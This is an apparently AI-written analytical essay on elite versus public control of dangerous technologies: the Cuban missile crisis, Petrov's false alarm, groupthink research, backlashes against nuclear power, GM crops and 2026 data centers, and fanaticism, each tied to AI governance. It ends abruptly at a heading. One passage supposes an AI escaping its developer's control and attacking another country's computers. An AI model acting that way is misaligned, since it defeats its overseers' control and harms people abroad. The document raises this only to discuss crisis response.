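In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy chose a blockade over an attack after five days of secret debate with about a dozen advisers. He ended the crisis with a concession he hid from the public. In another nuclear alarm, a single officer had minutes to judge whether an attack was real. The people who decided were often more cautious than those around them, but they also made dangerous mistakes and were lucky.

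Nuclear crises are the nearest precedent for a few people making AI decisions that could endanger everyone. They are a better guide to a sudden AI emergency than to the many routine decisions that shape AI.

### From air strike to blockade

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He assembled a group that became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, and secretly taped many of its meetings. The tapes are unusually candid because only Kennedy and possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general, knew about them, as Welch and Blight point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

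At least a dozen people spoke at President Kennedy's meeting on the evening of 16 October 1962. They included the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's deputy director, but nobody from Congress or an allied government. According to the transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition), Kennedy listed three options: bombing the missiles, bombing airfields and air defenses as well, or invading. The Joint Chiefs opposed the smallest strike because it would leave Cuba able to hit back. They preferred about five days of bombing, with 700 to 1,000 flights a day. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested a blockade instead, although he saw major defects in it.

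The group also disagreed about whether the missiles mattered militarily, with the Joint Chiefs thinking they changed the strategic balance substantially and McNamara thinking they did not change it at all. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviets in September not to put such missiles in Cuba. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he remarked. Having given the warning, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks.

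By the evening of October 18, most of the group had switched from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade, according to a note Kennedy dictated that night, which appears in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*. An air strike might miss some of the missiles, and a surprise attack would remind the world of Pearl Harbor. A blockade would give the Soviets time to reconsider and would not rule out bombing later.

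The Joint Chiefs still wanted a surprise attack. On October 19, General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", according to W. W. Norton's *Friday, October 19, 1962*. Kennedy announced the blockade on October 22 and called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war.

### How much did voters matter?

Fear of voters seems to have kept Kennedy from doing nothing, but it probably did not determine which action he chose. After Kennedy left the room on October 16, McNamara called the missiles "primarily a domestic political problem". A week later, Robert Kennedy told the president that Congress would have impeached him if he had not acted, and the president agreed. Midterm elections were two weeks away, and Republicans had made Cuba a campaign issue.

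Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, argues that pressure from voters and advisers would probably have led Kennedy to invade Cuba if the Soviets had not backed down. But Kennedy chose a blockade even though McNamara, on October 20, had listed "serious political trouble in the United States" among its disadvantages (*Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, JFK: The Last Speech, 2026). Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, also revealed in 1987 that he and Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose a compromise that Kennedy could accept. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have used this fallback, but it makes an invasion look less likely than Glaeser suggests.

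Politicians had helped create the public pressure. In the 1960 campaign, Kennedy blamed the Republicans for losing Cuba to communism and letting the Soviets get ahead in missiles. He kept making the missile claim after defense officials told him it was false. Two years later, he faced voters whom he and other politicians had taught to expect toughness.

### The concession that Kennedy hid

On October 26, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers considered the Jupiters obsolete but opposed this trade because they feared it would damage trust within NATO. Kennedy saw that he could hardly justify a war after refusing such an offer.

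That evening, Robert Kennedy privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months. Only a handful of American officials knew. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the deal in writing, Robert Kennedy returned the letter, saying it could do "irreparable harm to my political career", according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). The president misled three former presidents about the deal. He also secretly edited a magazine article that portrayed Adlai Stevenson, the adviser who had first urged him to consider a trade, as an appeaser.

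The last Jupiter missile in Turkey was dismantled in April 1963. According to the National Security Archive (2023), even the Pentagon lawyer who organized the removal did not know the reason. The full story came out only in the late 1980s.

Secrecy probably made war less likely, because it let Kennedy make a sensible concession that he thought voters would punish. But it also led Americans to believe for more than 25 years that firmness alone had made the Soviets back down. Kennedy apparently never told Vice President Lyndon Johnson about the deal. Johnson became president a year later and soon faced decisions about Vietnam.

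### The Soviet side and the submarine B-59

Khrushchev also decided with a small group. In May 1962 he persuaded the Communist Party's top leaders, some of whom had doubts, to send missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect the island, which American-backed exiles had invaded the year before. He also wanted to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons, which Glaeser puts at about 25,500 warheads to 3,300. Since the Soviets had to live with American missiles in Turkey, Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept Soviet ones in Cuba.

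Khrushchev had no election to fear, so he could announce his withdrawal while Kennedy kept his own side of the bargain secret. But Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964, partly because of his retreat over Cuba.

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled his own forces. The Soviet commander in Cuba had told his officers not to fire without his approval, but on October 27, while he was ill, they shot down an American spy plane. Many of Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack. They also did not know that the Soviets had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons on the island, which an invading army might have faced.

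The same day, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were nearly empty, and some of the men aboard had fainted from the heat. The Americans had sent Moscow an explanation of their signals, but it probably never reached the submarine.

Several Soviet sailors later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, called for the nuclear torpedo. Most accounts credit Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, with calming him. They disagree about how it happened:

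- Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team, said that Savitsky lost his temper underwater, then consulted Arkhipov and another officer and decided to surface. Mozgovoi (2002), in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, published this version.
- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, said that Savitsky panicked after surfacing, when searchlights and gunfire from American planes convinced him that war had begun. He ordered a dive, but a signalman was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signaling and called him back.

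Neither man saw what happened on the submarine's tower. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke publicly about it in 1997, he avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo or his own role, according to the National Security Archive (2022). It is also unclear whether Savitsky needed other officers' consent to fire, as popular accounts often claim. Arkhipov probably helped prevent a disaster, but the evidence does not establish that he cast a deciding vote against nuclear war.

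### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command center that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Just after midnight, the warning system reported one launch and then four more.

Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

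Petrov could not have launched a missile himself. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to respond, and they might have waited for radar confirmation. But his judgment determined what they heard first. He later said that he had been far from certain and that his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders.

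### Do groups correct their members' mistakes?

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group may care more about agreeing than about assessing the alternatives realistically. The danger is greatest when the group is under stress, has little contact with outsiders and has a leader who reveals a preference early. Members then keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for agreement, so they consider too few options and fail to plan for things going wrong.

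Janis's best-known example of groupthink was the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which Kennedy's advisers approved and which failed within three days. He used the Cuban missile crisis as an example of how to avoid it. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, brought in outside experts and encouraged his advisers to criticize one another. On October 19 they split into two teams to prepare competing cases, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*.

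Later research supports only parts of groupthink theory. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers found that groups with domineering leaders proposed fewer solutions, but that close-knit groups did no worse than others. In a 1992 study of historical accounts of major decisions, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that poor procedures predicted groupthink, but close ties and stress did not. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that newer evidence suggested Kennedy went ahead with the Bay of Pigs plan for political reasons, because he feared looking weak if he canceled it.

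The tapes also weaken the case that group discussion worked well in the missile crisis. ExComm quickly dismissed both doing nothing and using diplomacy without military pressure. Kennedy was willing to trade away the Jupiter missiles, which now looks like the right decision, but most of the group advised against it.

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, used three large experiments to test whether groups correct biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive:

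- **Reactive devaluation:** people think less of a proposal because a rival made it.
- **Intentionality bias:** people assume that someone who harmed them meant to do so.
- **Risk seeking over losses:** people gamble to avoid a certain loss. For example, they might accept a 50% chance of losing 10,000 soldiers to avoid certainly losing 4,000, although the gamble costs 5,000 lives on average.

In the experiment, groups were as biased as individuals. Giving a group a leader made no clear difference, and diverse groups did no better than groups whose members were alike. ExComm's reaction to the loss of the spy plane fits the second bias. But a short experiment cannot reproduce days of argument among experienced officials, and groups may be better than individuals at catching other errors, such as a missing fact.

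Who belongs to the group may matter more than its size. Center for Political Studies (2022) describes research on 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The research suggests that advisers' attitudes toward using force influenced policy. But presidents choose their advisers, so it is hard to separate the advisers' influence from the president's own wishes.

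### Are elites more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons?

The American public might do little to restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons. In July 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample a fictional news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could either invade and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. Some people read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill two million.

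About 60% of respondents approved of the nuclear strike in both cases, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). In the second case, the strike would kill 100 civilians for every American soldier it saved. When respondents had to choose between the two options, slightly under half preferred the strike that would kill two million. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) concludes that most Americans put protecting their troops and winning the war ahead of sparing foreign civilians.

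*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examined declassified records of Cold War wargames, in which elites seemed more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The senior American officials who played decided against nuclear attacks because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

These results do not establish that elites are more restrained than the public, because the two methods differ in several ways.

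| | Survey | Wargames |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Iran, which had no nuclear weapons | Often a nuclear power or its ally |
| Options | Two, which the researchers chose | Many, including other military moves and diplomacy |
| Participants | Individuals answering in private | Officials playing in front of colleagues |
| Period | 2015 | Cold War |

The difference in enemies is especially important because fear of retaliation restrained the officials, and the survey largely removed that fear. The same officials might have approved a strike on Iran, and the public might have rejected one if Iran could have destroyed Chicago in return. A fair test would give both groups the same scenario. Kertzer's earlier review of such paired experiments, mostly on other subjects, found that elites and the public usually reacted alike.

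Elites also differ from one another. On October 18, 1962, ExComm discussed what to do if the Soviets overran Berlin. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered, "Go to general war." Kennedy called a nuclear exchange "the final failure," according to History News Network.

### How far does the precedent apply to AI?

| | Cuban missile crisis | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders | Two leaders and small groups of advisers | Executives at several companies and officials in several countries |
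| Time | Thirteen days | Usually months, but perhaps hours in an emergency |
| Secrecy | Six days before the public knew, and decades for the Jupiter trade | High for training and classified tests, low for released products |
| Private companies | Built weapons but did not decide whether to use them | Own most leading models and decide what to train |
| Danger | Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do | Experts disagree about how severe it is |
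| Form of decision | One order could start a war | Many small decisions add up |

The comparison works best for an emergency, such as an AI escaping its developer's control and attacking another country's computers. A few people would have to act quickly with poor information. If the AI were Chinese, American officials might assume that Beijing had ordered the attack, as Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered the spy plane shot down. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 to reduce such misunderstandings, and the incident-reporting channel that China and the United States agreed to in 2026 could serve a similar purpose.

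The comparison is much weaker for ordinary decisions about AI. Kennedy and Khrushchev compromised partly because both understood what a war would do. An executive who thinks the danger from AI is small doesn't have that reason to stop. One cautious leader also could not halt AI development the way Khrushchev could order his missiles home.

Leaders may also never face a single decision about AI as clear as whether to bomb Cuba. The years before the missile crisis are a closer parallel. American leaders did not intend to cause a nuclear crisis when they put missiles in Turkey, backed an invasion of Cuba and issued public warnings, but each decision made one more likely or harder to escape. Companies and governments could likewise give up control over AI through a series of product releases and military contracts that each seemed reasonable.

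The peaceful outcome also does not prove that small groups handle such dangers well. If there had been ten nuclear crises, each with a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power), so a perfect record would not be very surprising even if leaders were taking terrible risks. Survivorship bias can make the risk look lower than it was, because a full nuclear war might have left few historians to record the failure. Historians' choice of events can also make the risk look higher, because near misses make dramatic stories and false alarms that routine checks caught early get less attention. The record therefore gives no reliable estimate of the risk.

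## When has public opposition overruled elites on a technology?

Public opposition has stopped or delayed several technologies that most political and business leaders supported, including nuclear power in Austria and genetically modified crops in much of Europe. It has usually succeeded where opponents had a legal way to block the technology or leaders feared an approaching election. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, but they have no comparable way to block the training, release or military use of an AI model.

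Voters could do little during nuclear crises, which leaders handled mostly in secret and within days. People have more chance to oppose a power plant, because it takes years to build and its neighbors can see it.

### Austria's unused nuclear plant

In the early 1970s, Austria's two main parties, its business federation and its trade unions all supported nuclear power. By 1978 the country's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, northwest of Vienna, was finished and needed only permission to start.

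The opposition formed without an accident to prompt it. The critics ranged from conservative farmers to left-wing students, and they pressed the government on where it would store the radioactive waste. The conservative People's Party, which had supported nuclear power while in government, refused to share responsibility for starting the plant. The Socialist chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, did not want to decide alone, so he called a referendum, which he expected to win.

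On November 5, 1978, about 50.5% voted against the plant, a margin of under 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents may have voted no for reasons that had little to do with nuclear power. But six months later the Socialists won a national election with 51% of the vote. The referendum had let Austrians reject the plant and keep the chancellor who wanted it, which an ordinary election would not have allowed.

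The decision lasted. Parliament banned nuclear power plants that December and added a ban to the constitution in 1999. The owners kept Zwentendorf ready to start until 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster a year later ended any realistic hope of opening it. Austria built a coal plant nearby instead.

### Modified crops in Europe

European officials and their scientific advisers mostly considered GM crops safe in the mid-1990s, and the European Union had approved several. American soybeans arrived in 1996, unlabeled, with modified and ordinary beans mixed together. Earlier that year, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. This made official assurances about GM food easy to doubt. Supermarkets soon began removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

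Opponents of GM crops could hold up approvals in the European Union by winning over a minority of national governments, because approving a crop required broad support among them. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Britain and Spain were more favorable to the crops. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004, although no law imposed a moratorium.

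The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals of GM crops. By then approvals had resumed, mostly for imports. European farmers still grow almost no GM crops apart from one type of maize, mainly in Spain. Since 2015, each EU country has been able to ban cultivation on its own territory.

Yet Europe imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed. The EU requires a label on GM food but not on meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed. The opposition succeeded mainly against products that shoppers could identify as GM. The result is also less settled than Austria's, because EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

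### Germany's nuclear exit

German elites were divided over nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase it out, but in autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, as the electricity companies wanted.

A tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down for three months. Her party faced an election on March 27 in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, and lost power there to the Greens and Social Democrats. In June, Germany's parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022.

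German voters had no legal veto. Merkel's government acted for them, and it is hard to tell how much she was influenced by fear of losing elections and how much by a real change of mind. She said Fukushima had shown that even an advanced country could not fully control the risk. The government's technical advisers had not found that German reactors needed to close immediately, and a court later ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant was unlawful. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the electricity companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

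Germany's nuclear phase-out continued after it had lost public support. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD thought closing them was wrong.

### A protest that failed

Much larger protests in West Germany had failed to stop a military technology. NATO decided in 1979 to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe if talks with the Soviet Union failed. In October 1983 about a million West Germans demonstrated against the missiles, and polls generally found majorities opposed. The Social Democrats, whose chancellor had supported NATO's plan, turned against it that November.

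Parliament approved the missiles a few days later by 286 votes to 226, and the first soon arrived. Opponents could not force a national referendum, and the constitutional court rejected a challenge from the Greens. Helmut Kohl, the new chancellor, had won an election in March and did not expect to face another for nearly four years, while Merkel in 2011 had less than three weeks before an election.

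Public opposition did not prevent the deployment of the missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy them in 1987. Some people partly credit the protesters, while others think the deployment made the Soviets negotiate.

### The data center votes of 2026

American opposition to data centers grew quickly, and many politicians noticed it late. One candidate told OPB that his campaign was not thinking about the subject in August 2025 (*Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, 2026). Developers then proposed four data centers in his district, and voters kept bringing them up. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called the opposition "very much a bottom up, organic movement" (New York Times, quoted in Alexander, *American opposition to AI grows*, 2026). This reverses the usual pattern, in which voters take their opinions on new and technical issues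 from party leaders, although progressive politicians had criticized AI for years.

According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centers that voters decided on November 3, 2026. Voters approved 27 measures, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. They rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, including four attempts to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centers and some other developments. Opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year.

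The results somewhat overstate the opposition's power. Nine of the 40 were nonbinding, including every measure in Illinois. The contests were also concentrated in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41, and opponents are most likely to demand a vote where they expect to win. But national polls also found majorities against having a data center nearby.

Partisanship made little difference to the local votes. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that areas passing restrictions did not show "much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans", as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), majorities of Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%) opposed data centers in their communities. Gallup found that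 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*.

Candidates in both parties adjusted to public opposition to data centers. According to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), ads mentioning data centers accounted for over $22 million of spending in support of Republicans and over $21 million in support of Democrats from January to August, and ads for both parties made largely the same case against the facilities.

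Governors changed both their policies and their rhetoric. *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*, in The Week, reported that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on data center construction. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, set standards to make data centers conserve water and pay their own costs. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order in August and ran an advertisement calling his opponent the "number one fan of data centers". According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a *Newsweek* webinar that Abbott and Shapiro had both grown more skeptical as the election approached. He attributed this to public resistance but had not seen their private polls.

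### Did the backlash decide any race?

Nobody has shown that public opposition to AI decided the 2026 elections. In a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters considered the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centers a major factor.

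The two results are compatible because a voter can call several issues "major factors" but can pick only one as the most important. Someone who blames data centers for a high power bill might still answer "the economy". The 1% figure therefore understates the influence of data centers, and the exit poll probably overstates it, since people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it.

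Even 1% could matter in a very close race. If all of those voters had switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would have moved by 2 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. But many of them would have voted for the Democrat anyway, so their actual effect was probably smaller.

Some winning candidates credit their opposition to data centers. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his pledge to fight data centers was critical, according to the Associated Press' *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, makes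 a similar case about a surprise Democratic victory in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

But these candidates ran in the Democrats' biggest congressional landslide in half a century. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) thinks the issue mattered but acknowledges other causes, including high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party. Abbott, a Republican, and Shapiro, a Democrat, both turned against data centers, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won, as one would expect if party mattered more than the issue. In the CBS exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted Republican.

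A better test would compare neighboring counties with similar voting histories, only some of which had a proposed data center. If the backlash changed votes, Republicans should have lost more support in the counties with proposals.

The issue could change policy without deciding any race, because politicians act on what they fear voters will do. Abbott announced his standards before anyone voted. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three newly elected Democratic governors have promised to reexamine data center expansion. Wall Street analysts told CBS News that they expected construction to slow in some places (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, 2026).

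### What successful opposition had in common

Five conditions seem to help opponents. The table shows which of them held in each case.

| Case | Visible local target | Legal veto | Costs concentrated on a few people | Available substitute | Divided elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | Yes | Referendum | Partly | Coal, hydropower, imports | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | Partly: labeled food | Votes of national governments | No | Ordinary crops | Yes |
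| German reactors | Yes | Only through the government | Partly | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | Yes |
| Missiles in West Germany (failed) | Yes: the bases | None | Partly | Disputed | Yes |
| US data centers | Yes | Local votes and zoning | Yes | Other sites | Yes |

Elites were divided in every case, including the one where opponents failed, so division alone is not enough for opponents to win. It probably helps by giving them an ally with formal power, as the five governments did in 1999. Some progressive American politicians want moratoriums on data centers, while moderates worry about national security and competition with China, according to McDowell News' *Data center issue splits Dems ahead of midterms*. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that the backlash led President Trump to defend the industry.

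Opposition to a technology is helped by harm concentrated in one place, but doesn't require it. GM food threatened no particular town. In Austria, the strongest opposition to a nuclear plant came from Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, where about 84% voted against it. People near a data center may hear the noise and worry about their water, while its customers live anywhere, so the neighbors are easier to organize.

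People can refuse a technology more easily when they have substitutes for it. In focus groups, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, told participants that data centers support services such as GPS and Netflix. According to Mills, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centers should be built.

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether opponents had a legal veto. Germany in 2011 is a partial exception, because an imminent election had a similar effect. Five famous cases can't establish which conditions are necessary, but they suggest that a large protest can fail, even with majority support, if opponents have neither a veto nor an upcoming election in which to punish politicians.

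### Would these conditions hold for AI models?

People who oppose data centers don't necessarily oppose AI. In a July 2026 Fox News poll that Alexander describes, opponents of data centers mostly cited energy and water, and far fewer cited dislike of AI. Inside Climate News' *A New Unifying Issue* compares the backlash to local opposition to wind and solar farms, whose neighbors may have nothing against renewable energy. It also links the backlash to anger at the power of technology companies. Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI affects how people see data centers.

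| Condition | Training a model | Releasing a model | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible local target | The building, but not the training | Visible but not local | Mostly secret |
| Legal veto | Over the site only | None for US voters | Only through Congress |
| Concentrated costs | Around the site | On some workers and creators | Mostly on soldiers and foreigners |
| Available substitute | Existing models | Older or rival models | Existing weapons |
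| Divided elites | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Voters have the most influence over training, because it needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. But a town that bans a data center cannot stop the company from moving to another county, state or country, or from training its model in a data center it already has. Refusals would slow training substantially only if they spread widely enough to limit the total supply of computing power. State legislatures could also take the decision away from towns, since towns get their powers from the state.

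The release of an AI model is easy to see, but it has no physical site where neighbors could object or a zoning board could refuse permission. In the United States, the company decides whether to release a model. A veto is possible elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, though regulators made that decision, not voters. People can refuse to use a product, but a boycott does little to stop others from using it. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them.

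Military use of AI resembles the 1983 missile deployment in West Germany, but is even harder to oppose. West Germans knew where the missile bases were, whereas secrecy would hide many AI systems from the people who might object. Officials would also argue that no existing weapon can substitute for AI if China has a better one. Elites disagree about military use, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows, but opponents outside government still need Congress or a court to act for them.

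This pattern gives the public more influence over where companies build data centers than over the AI models they develop. Most Americans want mandatory safety tests for AI, but a resident of Ohio can vote on a data center's electricity use and not on whether the models it runs must pass such a test.

### Democratic correction or costly error?

Supporters see such backlashes as a way for people to reject risks that others imposed on them. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the dispute as a test of democratic accountability. Opposition can also improve a project without stopping it. After Abbott set his standards, his office announced that OpenAI had committed to meeting them. European labeling rules gave shoppers a choice they did not have when the first soybean shipments arrived. Austria's ban has had broad support for decades, with little sign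 that voters regret it.

Critics have good evidence that some backlashes did harm. In a 2022 article, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear exit cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from air pollution deaths, because coal plants ran more. A 2014 review by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains varied widely and were larger in developing countries, so these averages are a poor estimate of what Europe gave up. European opposition also affected people who had no vote there. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a hunger crisis in 2002, partly because its officials worried about exports to Europe.

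It is too early to measure the cost of the data center votes. Trapnell notes that data centers can bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue, and Mamo points out that some parts of the country want the economic development. A six-month moratorium in Maine is easy to reverse if voters change their minds, unlike the demolition of a reactor.

A public decision can be legitimate and still do harm. Germans had every right to close their reactors, but more people probably died because they did. Voters responded to a danger they had seen on television, while the deaths from coal smoke were scattered and anonymous. They might make similar mistakes about AI, blocking a data center that would have done little harm and never hearing about a dangerous model in one they had already accepted. People who think advanced AI is moving too fast may welcome any delay, but a vote on a data center's water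 use gives them no say in how a company trains its models.

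## Are decision-makers insulated from popular fanaticism, and would advanced AI insulate them further?

Many people who make decisions about AI are already well insulated from popular fanaticism, because no electorate chooses company heads or China's leaders. Advanced AI could insulate leaders further by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers they now depend on. This would make it harder for a fanatical mass movement to control them, but also harder for anyone to stop a fanatical leader.

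### How many people want eternal punishment?

Fanatics, who are certain of their beliefs and willing to use any means against an out-group, would be especially dangerous with powerful AI if they also thought that some people should suffer forever. Althaus and colleagues wanted to know how many people hold that belief. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who passed attention checks and met other conditions. To count as favoring eternal punishment, a person had to give three answers:

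1. If hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish everyone evil with extreme suffering forever.
2. The most evil people should experience unbearable pain "forever", rather than for minutes, years or any other period.
3. At least 1% of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents gave all three answers, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The rates were slightly lower when the first question was instead about a system for inflicting endless pain on people who deserved it. The result for China, where most people are not religious, suggests that belief in a religious hell is not the only source of these views.

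The exact figures are unreliable. The participants were online volunteers, and 39% of one American sample were atheists or agnostics, against about 14% in a more representative one. In Pakistan only 13% of participants passed the checks, and many of those contradicted themselves. About 51% agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% gave all three answers. Some people may have rushed through the survey and agreed with the first statement just to show they disapproved of evil.

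The survey also did not test whether anyone would act on these beliefs. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on questions about fanaticism, but the correlations were modest (.26 to .37). Althaus and colleagues did not survey political elites separately, so their results can't show that leaders are less likely than the public to hold such views.

### How such views could reach power

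A minority can have influence beyond its numbers if it is unusually active. If 12% of adults favor eternal punishment and all of them vote, while only 30% of other adults vote, that 12% would cast about 31% of the votes. But they would have to care enough about the belief to organize around it, and there is no sign that they do.

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would give such people more direct influence by letting all of humanity deliberate about what the technology should aim for. Supporters hope that groups with different values could compromise. For example, people who care most about happiness and those who care most about wisdom could agree on a society with plenty of both. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would work with fanatics, because no compromise could have satisfied both Nazis and Jews. Excluding fanatics is also dangerous, because someone would have to decide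 who counts as one.

Fanatics have had the most influence when they led a government. Some rose to power with the support of a mass movement, while others seized it with a small, committed party and imposed their beliefs on everyone else.

The Nazis had a mass movement. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, during the Depression, which made them the largest party in parliament. Many of their voters were probably more desperate than fanatical. But President Paul von Hindenburg, not the voters, chose the chancellor, and he refused to appoint Hitler in August 1932. He relented in January 1933, after conservative politicians persuaded him that they could control Hitler in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Less than two months later, parliament gave that cabinet the power to make laws without parliament's consent.

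In Russia, the Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and then allowed an election the previous government had planned. They won about a quarter of the vote, far behind the Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants. Lenin, who had trained as a lawyer, believed that a party of professional revolutionaries understood the workers' interests better than most workers did. His government shut down the elected assembly after one meeting.

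More insulation from voters might have kept Hitler out of office, if the leaders it protected had been willing to use it against him. Hindenburg could resist the Nazis' popularity for a time, but his insulation also let a few advisers decide whether Hitler took office. In Russia, voters had already rejected the Bolsheviks, and insulation allowed Lenin to ignore them. Democratic elitism, the theory that elites protect democratic rules better than the public does, is therefore a risky reason to insulate leaders. A country has to choose its institutions before it knows who will control them, and insulation makes a bad choice of leader harder to correct.

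Lenin still depended on people who disagreed with him. By early 1921, peasants were rebelling against the seizure of their grain, and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once strong supporters of the Bolsheviks, had revolted. The government crushed the revolts, but it also replaced the seizures with a tax and allowed some private trade. These concessions protected peasants for less than ten years before Stalin began forcing them onto collective farms, and millions starved.

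### The supporters a leader needs

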